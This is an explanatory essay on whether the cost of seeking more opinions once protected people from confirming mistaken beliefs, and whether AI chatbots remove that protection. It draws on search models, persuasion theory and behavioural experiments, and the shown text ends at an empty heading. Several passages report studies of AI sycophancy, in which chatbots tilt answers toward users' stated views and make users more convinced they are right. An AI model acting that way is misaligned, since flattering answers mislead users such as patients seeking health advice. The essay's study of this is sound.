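# Search Costs as a Safeguard Against Seeking Confirmation, and What AI Changes

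## The claim and the terms it needs

A search cost is the money, time, effort, delay and embarrassment involved in getting one more opinion. Economists usually count such costs as a loss because they keep people from useful information. But they may also have had a benefit. Someone who wanted to hear that they were right, and whose first adviser disagreed, had to find another adviser, pay for the appointment and explain everything again. Some people presumably gave up before they found anyone who agreed. AI chatbots built on large language models will give another opinion in seconds, as often as the user likes. The hypothesis is that search costs protected people from some of their own mistaken beliefs, and that AI has removed this protection.

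### A patient who has heard one "no"

Ruth, an invented patient, has been tired for a year, sleeps badly, craves salt and needs coffee to get through the afternoon. She has read about "adrenal fatigue" and is certain she has it. James L. Wilson, a chiropractor and naturopath, proposed the condition in a 2001 book. His theory is that long-term stress exhausts the adrenal glands, the small organs above the kidneys that make the hormone cortisol. The Endocrine Society's patient leaflet *Adrenal Fatigue* (2022) says there is no scientific proof that the condition exists, and *Adrenal fatigue does not exist* (Cadegiani and Kater, 2016) notes that no endocrinology society recognises it. Ruth's doctor measures her cortisol, runs the standard stimulation test, finds both normal and tells her that her adrenal glands are fine.

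Real patients in Ruth's position often keep asking. McDermott (2024), in *Pseudo-endocrine Disorders*, describes people who request more hormone tests after earlier ones came back normal. They want a confirming opinion, meaning an adviser's statement that supports what the seeker already believes or wants to believe. Many people will supply one. Websites offer self-diagnosis questionnaires, laboratories sell unvalidated saliva tests, and some practitioners sell the remedies themselves. Getting her "yes" could harm Ruth. Some adrenal extracts contain steroid hormones, which can make a healthy person's own glands stop working, and the true cause of her tiredness, perhaps depression or sleep apnoea, would go untreated.

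A second invented patient, Paul, has the same complaints as Ruth and has also heard "no". But Paul has adrenal insufficiency, a genuine failure of the glands, and his doctor dismissed him without running the right test. Paul ought to ask again. He and Ruth look much the same from the outside, so anything that discourages her from seeking another opinion may discourage him too.

### Why wanting a belief is not enough

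Much of economics treats a belief as a tool for making better decisions. Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, calls this the instrumentalist model and rejects it. If the model were right, nobody would turn down free information, but people do. Some beliefs benefit people for reasons other than truth, and economists call this benefit belief-based utility. A belief can comfort a person or excuse her from doing something unpleasant, as when an addict denies having a problem because admitting it would oblige her to act. A belief can also win approval or show loyalty to a group. Ruth's belief gives her tiredness a name, a bodily cause and a treatment she can start on Monday, and depression would be a much less welcome explanation.

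Yet she cannot simply decide to believe it. No sum of money would get anyone to believe that two and two make five. Williams calls this limit a rationalization constraint, meaning that people can believe what they want only if they can find reasons that seem good. The idea comes from psychology, and its classic statement is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which reviews several decades of experiments. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memories for support, find some, and don't notice that they looked at only part of what they know. The result is an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda took from earlier researchers.

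In one experiment in the review, researchers led some participants to think that extraversion was beneficial and others to think that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts shifted their descriptions of themselves towards the favoured trait, but in every condition the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. Wanting to have the trait changed participants' beliefs about themselves only a little, because what they remembered about themselves limited the change.

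The constraint is easy to meet, because the reasons need only seem good to someone who already wants the conclusion. Why it exists is unsettled. Williams conjectures that people need to be able to defend their beliefs in argument with others. If he is right, a confirming opinion is an unusually useful kind of reason, since someone who believes they have an adrenal problem can defend that belief better by citing a doctor who agrees than by citing a feeling.

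Kunda's review is mostly about reasoning within one person's mind. It deliberately leaves out studies of which people or information someone chooses to observe, which is the kind of choice Ruth makes when she picks her next doctor. Williams adds the missing social step. When many people want to hold the same belief, others can gain money, attention or admiration by producing reasons for it. These suppliers compete for customers, who look for the best reasons while giving the least in return. Williams calls this a rationalization market. The suppliers need not lie, or even realise that they are supplying rationalizations. Like a defence lawyer, they can select facts that all support one side.

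Williams describes his article as speculative, and nearly all his evidence concerns American political media. He mentions health in a footnote as another area where such markets plausibly exist. McDermott's account of the trade in saliva tests and gland extracts fits the pattern well, though he does not frame it that way. If the theory is right, it complicates any simple story about AI, because competition would have been making it easier to find agreement on popular beliefs long before chatbots arrived. It also implies that these markets did not supply agreement on beliefs particular to one person. A man who wants to hear that he was right to stop speaking to his sister has no magazine or clinic catering to him, so he has to ask around.

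### Motivated search, one-sided questions and sycophancy

Suppose Ruth consults a chatbot and comes away with her opinion confirmed. The cause might be Ruth, the wording of her question, or the chatbot, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Motivated search means looking for opinions in order to reach a wanted conclusion, typically by continuing after a "no" and stopping after a "yes". The essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* explains that a hidden motive to accept the best option so far is also a motive to stop looking, while a hidden motive to reject it is a motive to suspend judgment. Motivated search can succeed even when every adviser is honest. If Ruth keeps putting a neutral question to careful doctors, one of them will eventually err in her favour, provided she can afford enough visits.

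A one-sided question is worded so that the answer tends to support one view, whether or not the asker intends it. Someone with no stake in the matter might type "symptoms of adrenal fatigue" into a search engine. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested queries about 13 disputed diagnoses, including adrenal fatigue, on two AI search services. When the query was just the name of the condition, every answer mentioned the dispute. When the query asked for symptoms, only 56% of answers from Google's AI Overview and 69% from Perplexity did so. They also asked why various medical procedures were "safe" and why they were "dangerous". Answers to the two wordings drew on largely different web pages, with an average overlap of 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The services may have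 changed since early 2025, but a question about symptoms still presupposes that the condition exists, and a literal answer doesn't challenge that assumption.

Such questions are common. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) analysed 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and looked for leading questions such as "will this drug work for my condition?", as opposed to "which drug would be best?". These made up about 23% of the messages asking for treatment recommendations. Two clinicians judged a sample of 75 leading questions and agreed that 18 (24%) asked about inappropriate treatments. We can't tell from the transcripts how many people were hoping for a "yes", because someone whose doctor had just prescribed a drug would word the question the same way.

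Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to sacrifice accuracy to match the user's stated or implied view. It often comes from training, where the people who rate a model's answers may prefer agreeable ones. Researchers define it differently. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) counts only cases where a model changes a factual answer in response to the user's opinion. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) includes any affirmation of the user's beliefs, preferences or self-image that displaces independent judgment, even if every statement is true, but excludes warmth and genuine agreement.

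The wider definition suits the hypothesis better, because a good rationalization can consist entirely of true statements. "Accuracy" therefore has to cover the balance of an answer as well as its individual sentences. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured that balance. When people discussed a decision with an ordinary chatbot, an average of 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the option they were already leaning towards, and the share was above half in 28 of 30 tasks. That figure alone does not prove sycophancy. People often lean towards an option because there are better reasons for it, and a fair adviser would then favour it too.

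A cleaner test holds the task fixed and varies only the view that the user expresses. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes this method as common in the field. The user's message must also contain no new evidence, a condition that *Pander Score* (2026) builds into its measure. A chatbot that changes its answer when Ruth reports a new blood result is not being sycophantic. Leading questions are a borderline case because their wording can imply a view, and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* treats them as one of the cues that can trigger sycophancy.

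### The hypothesis as five premises

1. People want certain beliefs confirmed.
2. Another's agreement helps them believe.
3. Finding agreement was costly.
4. The cost stopped mistaken searches more often than useful ones.
5. AI removes the cost without supplying a substitute.

If all five hold, more people will end up confident of things that are false. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

Testing **Premise 1** requires studies that separate wanting a conclusion from expecting it. ScienceDaily's *People's motivations bias how they gather information* (2019) reports that patients who receive a grave diagnosis ask for a second opinion more often than those who receive a mild one. This could reflect motive, but someone who cared only about the truth would also double-check a grave diagnosis, because an error would be more harmful. Kunda raised a similar worry about experiments in which people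 who tested positive for a fictitious enzyme deficiency rated the test as less accurate than people who tested negative. Healthy students have some reason to doubt a positive result. Her own study of caffeine came closer to isolating motive. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article about its dangers to women, while men, who presumably started with the same beliefs about caffeine, showed no such gap. Assigning the stake at random is better still. In another experiment in her review, participants watched a man get a perfect score at history trivia, and those who expected him as a partner judged him better at history than those who expected him as an opponent.

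Testing **Premise 2** requires experiments that randomly assign whether the adviser agrees, then measure participants' conviction. Cheng (2025) reports two such experiments, with 1,604 participants, in which interacting with a sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict. If the comparison group heard disagreement, the gap might arise because disagreement lowered their confidence, so a group that gets no advice is useful. For Ruth's case, we also need to know whether people discount a "yes" that follows several "no"s.

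Prices, waiting times and travel distances are evidence about **premise 3**, as are surveys about embarrassment, which those records don't capture. The measure has to be the easiest way to find agreement that a person would actually have accepted. McDermott mentions the surprisingly high bills that patients paid to practitioners of unproven hormone medicine, but a free online questionnaire may have given the same patients the answer they wanted.

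The argument depends most on **Premise 4**, and a count of abandoned searches cannot establish it. Imagine 100 patients who have been told "no", 80 of them rightly, like Ruth, and 20 wrongly, like Paul. A cost that stops half of each group leaves 40 patients like Ruth and 10 like Paul still searching, so there are fewer searches but the proportions are the same. A cost that stops 60 like Ruth and 5 like Paul leaves 20 and 15, so a larger share of those still searching were wrongly told "no". A cost could also have the opposite effect, if people who badly want to believe something will put up with more than people who merely suspect an error. The right evidence comes from a change in cost, such as a new fee or waiting period, with follow-up on what was really wrong with the patients who gave up and those who went on. The follow-up should also classify searches by how they end, because Ruth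 is mistaken about her adrenal glands, but her next doctor might be the one who finds her sleep apnoea.

**Premise 5** claims that search costs have fallen and that nothing has replaced them as a safeguard. The first claim depends on prices, access and how people behave when no human is listening, and the second depends on how the models answer. Stanford University (2026) quotes the researcher Myra Cheng: "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people." Cheng is worried about social skills, but the friction includes other people's willingness to disagree, which a chatbot could also supply. If Ruth asked one about her adrenal glands in ten different wordings and got the same well-founded "no" each time, the ease of asking would do her little harm. The second claim can therefore be tested by asking a model the same question repeatedly, varying the wording and the view the user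 reveals, and recording how often it abandons a well-founded answer.

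## How the cost of asking limits a search for agreement

Suppose Ruth, still convinced that she has adrenal fatigue, is wondering whether to see another doctor. Let *p* be the probability that a doctor endorses her mistaken belief, *V* the value to her of a "yes", and *c* the search cost of one consultation, with *V* and *c* both measured in money. Assume for now that *p* is the same for every doctor, that Ruth knows it, and that the doctors' answers are independent, so a "no" from one doctor doesn't change the chance of a "yes" from the next.

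### When one more opinion is worth its price

Another visit brings Ruth *pV* on average and costs her *c*, so it pays only if *pV* is greater than *c*. If a "yes" is worth 500 dollars to her and a visit costs 100, *p* must be above 0.2. When fewer than one doctor in five would agree with her, she stays at home. The cost protects her in that case, but not against mistaken beliefs that many doctors share. If the cost falls to one cent, the threshold falls to 0.00002, and she has reason to keep asking even if only one adviser in 40,000 would agree.

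Under these assumptions, Ruth either never starts searching or continues until a doctor agrees with her. A "no" doesn't change her chances with the next doctor, so if the first visit was worth making, the second is too. She will need 1/*p* visits on average, and her expected gain from the whole search is *V* − *c*/*p*. Nobody in this simple model gives up halfway, but a large part of the hypothesis is that people used to.

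The same expression appears in a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979 and that Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) survey in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*. A searcher faces closed boxes containing unknown prizes, pays to open each one, and keeps a single prize. Weitzman showed that she should work out a "reservation value" for every box, the prize in hand that would leave her indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. She should open the boxes in descending order of that value and stop once her best prize beats the value of every box still closed. A box that costs 20 to open and has a 0.2 chance of containing 240 (and otherwise nothing) has a reservation value of 240 − 20/0.2 = 140. Sato and Shirakawa (2026), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, study boxes with only two possible prizes, the closest match to a doctor's "yes" or "no". They assume that opening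 a box costs less than the probability of the better prize times the extra gain, which is Ruth's condition again.

Weitzman's model allows the boxes, here advisers, to differ from one another. Suppose an ordinary doctor charges 100 dollars and has a 10% chance of agreeing with Ruth, while a practitioner who sells adrenal supplements charges 300 dollars and has a 95% chance. The doctor's reservation value is 500 − 1,000, or minus 500, and the practitioner's is about 184, so Ruth goes straight to the practitioner despite the higher fee. Cost protects people from rare opinions only while they can't tell in advance who holds them. A list of sympathetic practitioners would weaken that protection even if every fee stayed the same.

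If she can't tell, she has to rely on the number of attempts. With *p* = 0.1, the chance that *n* doctors all refuse is 0.9ⁿ, so her chance of at least one "yes" is 27% in 3 tries, 65% in 10 and 96% in 30. Thirty tries would cost her $3,000 at the old price and 30 cents at the new one.

### What a "yes" is worth as evidence

A "yes" is weaker evidence for a belief the more often advisers say it when the belief is false. Suppose they say "yes" 80% of the time when a patient has the condition she suspects and 10% of the time when she doesn't. If 1,000 patients each ask one adviser, and 100 of them have the condition, 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the healthy ones hear "yes". Of these 170 patients, 80 are ill, so a "yes" raises a patient's probability of being ill from 10% to 47%.

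Now suppose that each patient asks ten advisers and her husband learns only that at least one agreed. Practically all 100 ill patients can report this, but so can about 586 of the 900 healthy ones. The probability is now about 15%. As the number of advisers grows, the news that somebody agreed becomes almost worthless:

| Advisers asked | Chance of at least one "yes" if the belief is false | Probability that the belief is true, given at least one "yes" |
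|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 47% |
| 3 | 27% | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% |
| 30 | 96% | 10% |

Ruth knows more than her husband because she heard the refusals. If her first "yes" comes from the third adviser, the chance of that sequence is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% for an ill patient and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% for a healthy one. Counting both refusals lowers the probability of illness to about 4%, below the 10% she started with, because at these rates a "yes" outweighs one "no" but not two.

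Selection neglect means taking a favourable opinion at face value and ignoring the unfavourable ones that came before it or were filtered out. If Ruth did this, she would put her probability at 47% when it should be 4%. The stopping rule assumes that a "yes" after two refusals is worth the full 500 dollars to her, which is true only if she overlooks the refusals or wants the "yes" for some purpose other than working out whether she is ill. Whether people really make this mistake is an empirical question, covered in the next section.

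### How refusals can make someone give up

It is also odd to assume that Ruth knows *p*, because *p* depends on whether she is right, and she is wrong about that. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that she has the condition. Using the rates above, she expects the next doctor to agree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, so a 100-dollar visit seems well worth the price. If she treats each refusal as evidence, her confidence falls to 67% after one, 31% after two and 9% after three. She then gives the next doctor only a 16% chance of agreeing, which makes another visit worth about 81 dollars to her. That is less than it costs, so she gives up.

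By that point, 27% of patients like Ruth have found a "yes", compared with 99% of patients like Paul if they start out equally confident. This is the best case for the hypothesis, since the cost stops most mistaken searches and almost no useful ones.

This protection depends on the price of a visit, though. Even a patient who has become sure that she is wrong has a 10% chance of a "yes" at her next visit, and if she still values a "yes" at 500 dollars, that chance is worth 50 dollars. At any price below that, she never has a reason to stop, so in this example the protection disappears long before the price approaches a cent. The protection also depends on her learning from refusals. If she blames each refusal on a doctor who didn't listen, her estimate stays at 73% and she keeps paying 100 dollars a visit until someone agrees.

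### When someone else has to be convinced

Ruth may want a "yes" to show to her husband, her employer or an insurer. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) analyse this kind of situation in *Strategic Private Experimentation*. An agent wants a decision to go his way, whatever the truth. He can run as many experiments as he likes, each at a cost. Each experiment has the same known chance of pointing to the truth. He can't invent results, but he can hide unfavourable ones, and he can't prove that he ran no others. The decision maker knows all this and can set a standard of evidence, which is the number of favourable results he must produce before she agrees.

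His results can convince her because he gives up more often when the truth is against him. He meets more failures in that case, and each one makes him more pessimistic about the next experiment. So if he does collect the required number of successes, she has some evidence that the truth is on his side.

To see the role of cost, suppose each experiment is right seven times in eight, both states of the world are equally likely at the start, and a favourable decision is worth 500 dollars to the agent. Suppose also that the decision maker asks for one favourable result.

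- At more than 250 dollars per experiment he doesn't begin, because his first attempt has only an even chance of success.
- At 125 dollars he tries once and quits if he fails. A favourable result means that his claim is true with probability 87.5%.
- At 80 dollars he quits only after two failures, and the probability is 81%.
- At 60 dollars he never quits, because even if he were certain that he was wrong, a one-in-eight chance of a misleading success would be worth 62.50. He always turns up with a favourable result, which leaves the probability at 50%, where it started.

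The decision maker can respond by demanding more favourable results. If she demands two at the 60-dollar price, an agent whose first experiment fails no longer finds it worthwhile to continue, and two results bring the probability back to 87.5%. In general, Felgenhauer and Schulte show that the minimum standard of evidence stays the same or rises as experiments get cheaper. At one cent each, she would have to demand more than 6,250 favourable results, and if experiments are free, no number is enough. If she has time to consider only ten results, he cannot persuade her when experiments cost 6.25 dollars or less.

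They apply this to academic publishing, where computers and the internet have made it easier to search for supporting results. The average article in the journal *Econometrica* grew from about 19 pages in 1985 to 37 in 2009, which fits their prediction that authors must supply more arguments, though articles may have grown for other reasons. The problem has since become worse in experiments with AI agents. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers can try another version of an experiment for "seconds and pennies", and that many of their choices don't show in the published work.

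The decision maker in this theory is never systematically fooled, because she anticipates the hidden failures and discounts what she hears. Part of the loss therefore falls on people with a good case. Paul's employer might disbelieve his sound diagnosis, knowing how easy it is to find a doctor who will agree. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, find a similar loss when a well-informed proposer picks one of several policies and the responder can't evaluate it. In their example, a policy worth *x* to the proposer is worth 2 − *x* to the responder, and *x* averages 1, so a policy chosen at random would benefit both on average. But the proposer's favorite has an average *x* of 1.83 when there are three policies and 2.08 when there are four. A responder who never has the expertise to judge therefore accepts if the proposer had up to three policies to choose from and refuses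 if there were four or more. Both can end up worse off when the proposer gets better at finding options.

Disclosure helps only if the listener knows how much there is to disclose. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who runs one public experiment and may then run more in private. If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can prove that nothing is missing by accounting for all of them, but a receiver who is unsure of that number may remain suspicious. If Ruth showed her husband letters from three doctors, he would still have to know that there was no fourth letter.

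Felgenhauer and Schulte also consider a researcher who can publish a finding in either direction and therefore argues for whichever side has more evidence. In that case, low experiment costs are desirable because they encourage research without making the reported result less informative. A patient who just wants to know why she is tired is in much the same position.

### Shopping pays only when advisers disagree

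If every doctor would give Ruth the same answer, she gains nothing by asking another. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) uses this point to explain the inflated credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that issued a security could get a private rating from each of several agencies and publish only the best. In the paper's model, every agency is honest and its ratings are right on average, but the published rating tends to be too high because it is the highest of several. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the higher of two ratings exceeds the truth by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, and the highest of ten by 1.54.

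The incentive to shop for ratings therefore depends on the size of their standard deviation. Agencies gave nearly identical ratings to simple bonds, so issuers had little to choose between. Complicated mortgage securities left more room for judgement, and their ratings varied more. In a column for CEPR, the Centre for Economic Policy Research, the two economists note that issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and suggest that the incentive to shop did not take effect until securities became complex enough. But when ratings become too noisy, investors ignore them, and issuers have no reason to buy any.

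The theory requires investors to take published ratings at face value. Skreta and Veldkamp assume that they do, arguing that investors had learned to trust ratings when most securities were simple. If investors suspected that issuers were withholding ratings, issuers would no longer profit from shopping for them. The theory fits the fact that complex securities defaulted more often than corporate bonds with the same rating, but Skreta and Veldkamp accept that bad luck could also explain this.

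Medical opinions also vary much more on some questions than on others. In *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany*, where most patients had knee, spine, hip or shoulder problems, independent specialists confirmed only about a third of the original treatment recommendations. By contrast, 89% of cancer patients in one Dutch study found the second opinion largely or completely consistent with the first, though two-thirds had expected it to differ. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026), a review of 60 publications, describes that study and cites an earlier review in which second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12% to 69% of cases.

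None of these figures is an estimate of *p*, because a different answer isn't necessarily the one the patient wanted, and often it is a better one. In one of the German studies that Jahanzeb covers, 35% of first consultations for breast and gynaecological cancers did not follow the guidelines, and second opinions improved care in 57% of cases. In the Israeli survey *Seeking a second medical opinion*, 91% of the people who stated a preference preferred the second opinion, which could mean that second opinions were more accurate or more welcome. Where doctors disagree a lot, Ruth is more likely to find someone who will confirm her mistake, but Paul is also more likely to find someone who will correct his doctor's.

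### Advisers who make the same mistakes

Doctors' answers are rarely independent of each other, even when the doctors have never met, although the example so far has assumed that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) discusses this assumption in the mathematics of majority voting. People who don't influence each other can still make the same errors because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. Ruth's doctors probably had similar training, and they may all be looking at the same blood test. Some may also keep disagreements to themselves. In Dutch interviews with 26 cancer and blood specialists, which Jahanzeb summarises, doctors giving second opinions avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationships with the referring doctors.

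Shared judgement can protect people even when asking is free. Suppose that doctors still endorse mistaken beliefs 10% of the time on average, but that in four cases out of five the evidence is so clear that no doctor would agree with the patient, and in the fifth it is so misleading that half of them would. After 30 consultations, only 20% of mistaken patients have found a doctor who agrees, and the rest never will, however many doctors they ask. When the answers were independent, 96% had found one after the same number of consultations.

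A patient who doesn't know which situation she is in also has a reason to stop, because each "no" makes it more likely that hers is one of the clear cases. Her chance of a "yes" at the next visit is 10% at the start, about 6% after one refusal and 3% after two. If a "yes" is worth 500 dollars to her and each visit costs 20 dollars, she would give up after two refusals. At one cent per visit, she would carry on until the thirteenth refusal. But the lower price raises her overall chance of finding agreement only from 15% to 20%, because most of the extra consultations are with doctors who all see the same clear evidence.

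The same correlation harms the unlucky fifth. They find a "yes" quickly and can easily collect several more, which look like separate confirmations but mostly reflect one piece of misleading evidence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on this number tend to be "remarkably low".

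Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and at that level even an unlimited number of similar judges would carry less information than three independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Someone who puts a question to several different models may therefore find less disagreement to exploit than among several people, but should also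 give the models' agreement less weight. Asking one model repeatedly is different, because rewording the question may change its answer.

### Changing costs and advisers who are usually wrong

The cost of asking rarely stays constant either. Suppose *p* is 0.3, so a visit is worth 150 dollars to Ruth. The first visit costs 100 dollars, and each later one costs 20 dollars more than the one before because she has to travel further. The fourth would cost 160 dollars, so she stops after three, with a 66% chance of having found a "yes". Costs might also fall as she gets used to telling her story. The same fee is also a bigger obstacle for some patients than for others. Jahanzeb reports that people with health insurance and higher incomes were generally more likely to seek second opinions, and that in one study insurance doubled the odds. Such a barrier selects patients by what they can afford,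 which has no obvious connection with whether their first doctor was right.

The last assumption is that advisers are right more often than not. This is probably true of doctors, averaged over all patients. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that people who are reliable in general can be wrong most of the time on particular cases where the evidence is misleading. Paul's might be such a case. If his symptoms are so unusual that only one doctor in ten would recognise his disease, he has a 27% chance of a correct diagnosis in three visits and a 96% chance in thirty, the same as Ruth's chances of finding someone to endorse her mistake. If he knows how poor his chances are, values the diagnosis at 500 dollars and has to pay 100 a visit, he stays at home too, and the cost of asking keeps his doctor's error from being corrected.

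## Whether people keep asking until they hear what they want

The clearest way to test whether people search for agreement is to give a randomly chosen group a reason to want a particular answer, then compare how long they search with how long everyone else does.

### Free information and a reason to want one answer

The economists Si Chen and Carl Heese did this with 496 people, mostly students, at a laboratory in Bonn. They published the results in *Fishing for Good News* (Chen and Heese, 2026). The details and figures here come from a draft (Chen and Heese, 2021).

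Each "dictator" (economists' term for the participant who decides) chose between two options, x and y. One would take 4 euros from another participant and the other would do no harm, but the dictator didn't know which was which. For about half the dictators, x also paid a bonus of 1.25 euros. The rest got no bonus from either option, so they had no reason to hope that x was the harmless one. All the dictators knew that x was harmless for 7 in every 20 of them.

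Before choosing, the dictators could draw balls from a computerised box. If x was harmless, 60 of the 100 balls were white and 40 were black, and if x was harmful the numbers were reversed, so a white ball was good news for anyone who wanted the bonus. The draws were free and took about a third of a second each, and the computer put every ball back before the next draw. Dictators could stop at any time, though some had to draw at least one ball. After each draw the screen showed the correct probability that x was harmless, given all the balls so far, so nobody had to remember earlier draws or do any arithmetic. A white ball on the first draw raised the probability from 35% to 45%, and a black ball lowered it to 26%.

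The bonus lowered the rate at which dictators stopped searching by 25% when they had seen more black balls than white, and raised it by 15% when they had seen more white balls. Its effect differed significantly between bad and good news (p = 0.03). Because dictators were offered the bonus at random, it must have caused this motivated search.

The tendency was stronger among dictators who scored above the median on a short reasoning test. Their rate of stopping was 32% lower after mostly bad news and 27% higher after mostly good news. The effects among lower scorers were not statistically significant. Chen and Heese conclude that people were searching strategically rather than getting confused.

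Even so, most people lost interest within a minute or so. The median dictator drew five balls, although drawing a hundred would have taken 30 seconds and removed nearly all doubt. In the simple model of Ruth's search, by contrast, a person who gets advice for free keeps asking until someone agrees with her.

### Why the search did no measurable harm

People who stop when the news is good don't end up too optimistic, as long as they count every ball. If the screen shows 61%, x is harmless in 61% of such cases, whatever the dictator's reason for stopping there. Across all dictators, the final probabilities must average about 35%, which is where they started. A dictator can arrange to get mild reassurance often, but then she will sometimes get strong discouragement.

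In Chen and Heese's model, a dictator who picks x gains the bonus *r* but feels guilty about the risk of hurting someone. In one version, her guilt is θ(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability that x is harmless and θ is the guilt she would feel if she were certain of doing harm. Without a bonus, this dictator would keep drawing until she was practically certain which option was harmless. With a bonus, she stops and chooses x once *p* reaches √(1 − *r*/θ), but she still won't choose y until she is practically certain that x is harmful.

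Suppose she would give up 2 euros to avoid the guilt of harming someone for certain. With a bonus of 1.25 euros, she stops and takes the money once *p* reaches 61%. Starting from 35%, she has a 57% chance of getting there. She hurts the other person in 39% of those cases, or 22% of all cases. A dictator who has no bonus to gain and is content to be 65% sure picks y without drawing any balls, and hurts someone 35% of the time. Wanting the money can therefore make a person gather more information, and that information can reduce harm.

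In the experiment, 68% of receivers escaped the loss when the dictator had a bonus at stake, against 73% when the dictator didn't, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.17). In the 2021 draft, Chen and Heese estimated that only 62% would have escaped if dictators with a bonus had searched like those without one, so they credited the biased search with an improvement of six percentage points. The published abstract is more cautious, reporting "no evidence the selfish motive worsens others' outcomes" and suggesting that the biased search is the reason. The sample is too small to rule out a fair amount of harm, though. By a rough calculation, the true effect of the bonus could be anything from 13 percentage points worse to 3 points better.

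This result is some evidence against the idea that easy search is dangerous in itself. The information was free and people searched with a bias, yet no clear harm followed. But the information was also unbiased, and the screen showed an accurate running total. Ruth has neither advantage when she goes from doctor to doctor. Chen and Heese also kept the information free throughout, so their experiment didn't test whether charging for it would have protected anyone.

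### When people would rather not ask

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, because people turned down free information. In the best known, *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), a participant called the dictator could take $6 and leave another person $1, or take $5 and leave $5. *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?* (Larson and Capra, 2009) reports that 74% chose the equal split. In another version, a coin flip decided whether to swap the other person's two payments, so taking $6 might leave them $5 and taking $5 might leave them $1. Dictators could click a button to find out for free, but about half didn't. When the payments had not been swapped, only 37% chose the equal split.

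Clicking takes a little effort, which might have deterred some people from finding out. Larson and Capra therefore repeated the experiment with paper folders, so that finding out and staying ignorant took the same effort. They had only 54 students, half of them dictators, but 53% of those offered the choice still preferred not to know.

The button revealed the whole truth at once. A dictator who would happily take the 6 dollars without knowing the truth had nothing to gain from pressing it. Good news would leave her choice unchanged, and bad news would make her either give up a dollar or feel bad. With the balls in Bonn, people could also look at some of the information and stop when they wanted. In Chen and Heese's model, the kind of person who fishes for good news will avoid information if she can only have all of it or none.

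What someone believes at the start also affects how much they search. In Bonn, 26 dictators with a bonus at stake drew no balls, and 25 of them took the bonus. They were already comfortable with the choice they wanted to make. A person whose current belief conflicts with what she wants has more reason to search. Ruth might therefore have put off the cortisol test while she could still comfortably believe she had adrenal fatigue, and started searching in earnest only after the result came back normal.

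Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, add that learning something makes people think about it more, so people seek out news they expect to enjoy and avoid news they expect to dislike, even if it would be useful. In five online experiments with 2,361 participants, people were keener to learn how they had done on a test when they expected good news, and also when the question seemed important or was still fresh in their minds, although the answer had no practical use. By this account, making advice free removes only one of the reasons for not asking. Ruth could refuse a free blood test and look forward to an expensive appointment with a sympathetic practitioner.

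### A lower standard for welcome answers

Someone might also stop early because she finds a welcome answer more convincing. Chen and Heese prevented this by displaying the probabilities, but an older experiment by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez left people to judge for themselves. *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, on the blog Decision Science News, describes how the psychologists told participants that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a test strip and waited to see if it would turn green. Some believed that green meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they were ill. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

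The extra caution could be sensible, as with second opinions on a grave diagnosis. That justification is weaker for another experiment in the same 1992 paper, *Motivated Skepticism*, because nobody's health depended on the answer. Participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering information about him. According to Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

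But people don't believe good news more readily on every subject. Thaler (2020) asked participants to answer factual questions with a figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. He then showed them a message that the true figure was higher, or lower, than theirs and asked how likely the message was to be true. Since they had considered both equally likely, neither message should have seemed more believable. On subjects where one answer was merely more pleasant, such as cancer survival rates, the more than 1,500 participants trusted good news no more than bad. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) used the same method and did find that people trusted messages more when these suited their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime and climate change.

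So a pleasant answer isn't enough to bias people, who may also need to have something invested in it, such as a political loyalty. Ruth's belief about her own body is more personal than a national survival rate, and she has already defended it to a doctor. That makes bias more likely in her case, but Thaler didn't test a belief like hers in either experiment.

### Whether people allow for what they haven't seen

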